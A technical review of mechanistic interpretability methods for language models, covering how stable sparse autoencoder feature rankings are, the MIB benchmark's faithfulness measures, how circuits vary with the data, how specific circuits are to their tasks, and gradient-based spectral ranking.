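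### Rankings that change with the sparse autoencoder

A ranking of sparse features can be unreliable even if every effect in it is exact. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. For each autoencoder, they took the 50 features that raise the model's loss most when set to zero. Their sharing measure is the percentage of these 50 that have a counterpart in a second autoencoder, meaning a feature of any rank whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the first feature's direction.

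In five models, the most important features were harder to find again than features overall. Only 5% to 11% of the top 50 had a counterpart, compared with 47% to 63% of all features.

The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. They make the activations vary mostly along a single direction, which accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder can represent this direction with one feature, or with several whose other components cancel. For example, it can build (10, 0, 0) by adding (5, 5, 0) and (5, −5, 0). A second autoencoder may use (5, 0, 5) and (5, 0, −5) instead. The cosine similarity between features from the two autoencoders is then only 0.5, so none of them counts as shared.

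Removing (5, 5, 0) leaves (5, −5, 0), which has a large error in the second coordinate. Delisle and Tan found that, in four models, such sideways errors reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing a top feature. Removing both features in the example would eliminate the sideways error, so the effects of removing each one can't simply be added.

When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, overlap among the top 50 rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The original ranking used exact ablations, so gradient error can't explain its instability. Gradient-times-activation scores that predict these ablations well would produce unstable rankings too, and Zhang and Wang found that first-order scores for sparse features can be very accurate in GPT-2 small. Delisle and Tan's ablations removed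 one feature at a time from one layer, so they could reveal unstable rankings but not errors in scores summed across features or layers.

### Recovering a known circuit

Syed and colleagues also tested whether edge scores recover circuits that people had found by hand for the documentation task, the John and Mary task and the year task. They compared the scores with ACDC, an automated method that patches the model's edges in turn and discards those with little effect. Edge attribution patching took far less computation and recovered the known edges better on two of the three tasks. The better recovery is surprising, because edge attribution patching only approximates what ACDC measures.

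This result is consistent with the $R^2$ of 0.27, because the scores only have to rank a circuit's edges above the others to recover it, and even very inaccurate scores can do that. On the John and Mary task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores with an absolute value above 0.25. Syed and colleagues point out that the hand-made circuits may also contain mistakes. On the documentation task, they got the best results by using edge scores to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

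The *MIB* benchmark uses a small transformer trained to carry out the John and Mary task with a known circuit, so it doesn't rely on hand-made circuits. It measures the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Ordinary edge scores achieved 0.73, and a version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations inside the model achieved 0.81. Exact edge patching achieved only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Random scores should average 0.5, so the results are fairly noisy, but the exact effects of single edges clearly didn't identify the circuit here.

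In both studies, an edge covers every position. If positive and negative scores cancel across positions, an edge in the known circuit can drop in the ranking. The test would count this as an error, and it would look the same as an error caused by a bad gradient.

### Keeping the behaviour when the rest is patched

The main part of MIB measures faithfulness on real models. It covers the John and Mary task, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours and school science, using GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. For a circuit $C$ in the full model $N$, with $m$ the logit difference,

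$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result of patching every component. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference.

The benchmark builds circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and calculates two areas from the resulting faithfulness curve. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half of the range and 1.5 over the other half, the performance ratio is 1 and the distance is 0.5. The benchmark also ranks edges differently for each measure. For the performance ratio, it picks the edges with the highest signed scores, which support the behaviour. For the distance, it picks those with the largest absolute scores, so the circuit also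 includes edges that oppose the behaviour.

The table shows circuit-model distances.

| Method | GPT-2, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary edge scores | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

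Exact patching again does badly on some tasks. *MIB* suggests this may be because exact patching is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, or because the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once. In the second case, the effects would not be additive, and a better gradient would not fix that. But the benchmark also includes a method that learns which edges to keep while many are switched off together, so it should account for interactions between edges. That method scored 0.03, 0.03 and 0.20 on these tasks, no better than EAP-IG, so the small number of examples may matter more.

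The distance depends heavily on the reference activation. On GPT-2, ordinary edge scores had a distance of 0.03 with a second prompt as the reference and 0.29 with average activations, partly because the test also patches with the second prompt. The distance also depends on the unit being scored. Over five tasks on Llama-3.1 8B, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists an average distance of 0.08 for ordinary edge scores and 0.41 for scores of single neurons with integrated gradients. Each included neuron counts as its share of all the edges that leave its component, so the neuron circuits need many more edges for the same behaviour.

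Both areas give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the range. A method whose circuits failed completely below that size and worked perfectly above it would have an excellent distance of about 0.01. Two methods with similar distances, such as 0.02 and 0.03, can therefore differ greatly in how well their small circuits work.

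*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that the most effective strategies in the competition, which was built on MIB, combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. This suggests that noise is a substantial part of why the scores mispredict the results of interventions.

MIB keeps or patches an edge at all positions at once. The signed sum over positions is the right first-order estimate for this intervention, but the benchmark can't be used to test whether a circuit with separate positions would be better. Haklay and colleagues tested such circuits directly and found that they were. Faithfulness on MIB does test whether scores from different layers can be compared in one ranking, but low faithfulness could be caused by the gradients, the aggregation or interactions between edges.

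### How much a circuit depends on the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

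The average can be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 400 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But when a cutoff determines which edges are in the circuit, small errors can change the result, because edges that score just above or below the cutoff can easily cross it.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much the circuits change by resampling the original dataset with replacement 100 times and finding a circuit for each new dataset with EAP-IG. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number in either. The average over three tasks and three models was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average exceeds 0.8.

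Surprisingly, the index was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges, but the averages may not be comparable because the paraphrasing test didn't include the subject-verb task.

They also changed how they combined scores over examples. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, adding the scores gave a circuit of 16 edges, with an index of 0.571 relative to the median circuit of seven set-ups. Taking the median score gave 10 edges and an index of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on 20% of examples. The comparison therefore shows that aggregation changes the circuit, but not which circuit is right. On the John and Mary task, both versions disagreed with the model on 69% of examples, so neither circuit explained much.

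Part of the instability comes from EAP-IG itself, which multiplies an average gradient by the sender's total change. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_a M(x^k) \cdot (a^{k+1} - a^k),$$

where $x^k$ is the $k$-th blend of the two prompts and $a^k$ is the edge's activation on it. This is the discrete form of conductance. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, and the slope is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1, while the corrected score is 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8. On four GPT-2 and Pythia models, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with the new scores as with EAP-IG, and often more, at similar faithfulness.

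More accurate scores don't help if the average combines prompts that the model handles with different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. An average over both groups describes a mixture that the model may not use on any single prompt. The average could still be stable across datasets with the same mix of templates, which may be why Méloux and colleagues found fairly high overlap after paraphrasing.

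### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A circuit can be stable and causally important without revealing much about the task. Li and Subramani tested this on five models and six tasks. They took the top 10% of components for each prompt and kept those that appeared for at least half of the prompts, instead of adding up the scores.

When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, these task circuits covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit for EAP-IG and 78.4% for RelP. But for EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. When the components were single neurons, the circuits were much more specific to their tasks but covered only about 4% of each prompt's own circuit.

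The choice of unit explains much of this. An MLP block's score combines thousands of neurons, while an attention head is a much smaller part of the model. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and the top 10% contains 23 components. Its circuit for almost any task is therefore close to a list of its MLP blocks, so the circuit is bound to be consistent and not specific to the task.

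The removal test sets whole groups of components to zero, so it measures their joint effects and can detect when a ranking favours components that every task needs. It can't detect cancellation between token positions, because each component covers all of them. The scores use a second prompt as the reference, so they estimate the effect of a different intervention from setting components to zero, but Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used average activations instead of zero.

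### Rankings from the directions of gradients

Some researchers have dropped the second prompt to avoid depending on prompt pairs. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues use gradients with respect to the model's weights, averaged over paraphrases of each example. They treat each layer's attention and MLP as separate blocks and apply singular value decomposition to each block's gradients to find the main directions that the examples share. They keep enough directions to account for 95% of the gradients' squared size. A head or MLP matrix scores highly if it carries a large share of these directions relative to its number of weights, and if the gradients in its block point the same way across examples.

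This isn't a gradient-times-activation score, but it contains a sum over positions. If a weight matrix $W$ computes $y_t = W x_t$ at every position $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial W} = \sum_t \left(\nabla_{y_t} M\right) x_t^{\top} .$$

Multiplying this gradient by $W$ entry by entry and summing gives $\sum_t \nabla_{y_t} M \cdot y_t$, the signed sum of the plain scores, so contributions from different positions can cancel before the decomposition begins.

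The method also discards the size of the gradients in each block. Multiplying every gradient in one block by 100 would leave all the scores unchanged, because they depend only on the gradients' directions. A layer that barely affects the output can therefore score as high as one that has a large effect. Heat maps that normalise each layer separately have a similar problem.

Rankings based on the aggregated scores matched or beat edge attribution methods on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The test patches the top-ranked parts of the model with activations from a second prompt and measures how quickly the metric changes. On the John and Mary task, the top ten selections were all heads from the known circuit, but this result doesn't measure how many of the circuit's heads the method missed.

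The test ranks parts from all layers together, so a serious error in comparing layers should have hurt the results. But the edge-based rankings double count because they add the scores of a component's incoming and outgoing edges. Summing only the signed scores of the outgoing edges would have been a fairer baseline, and it might have shown a smaller advantage for the spectral method.
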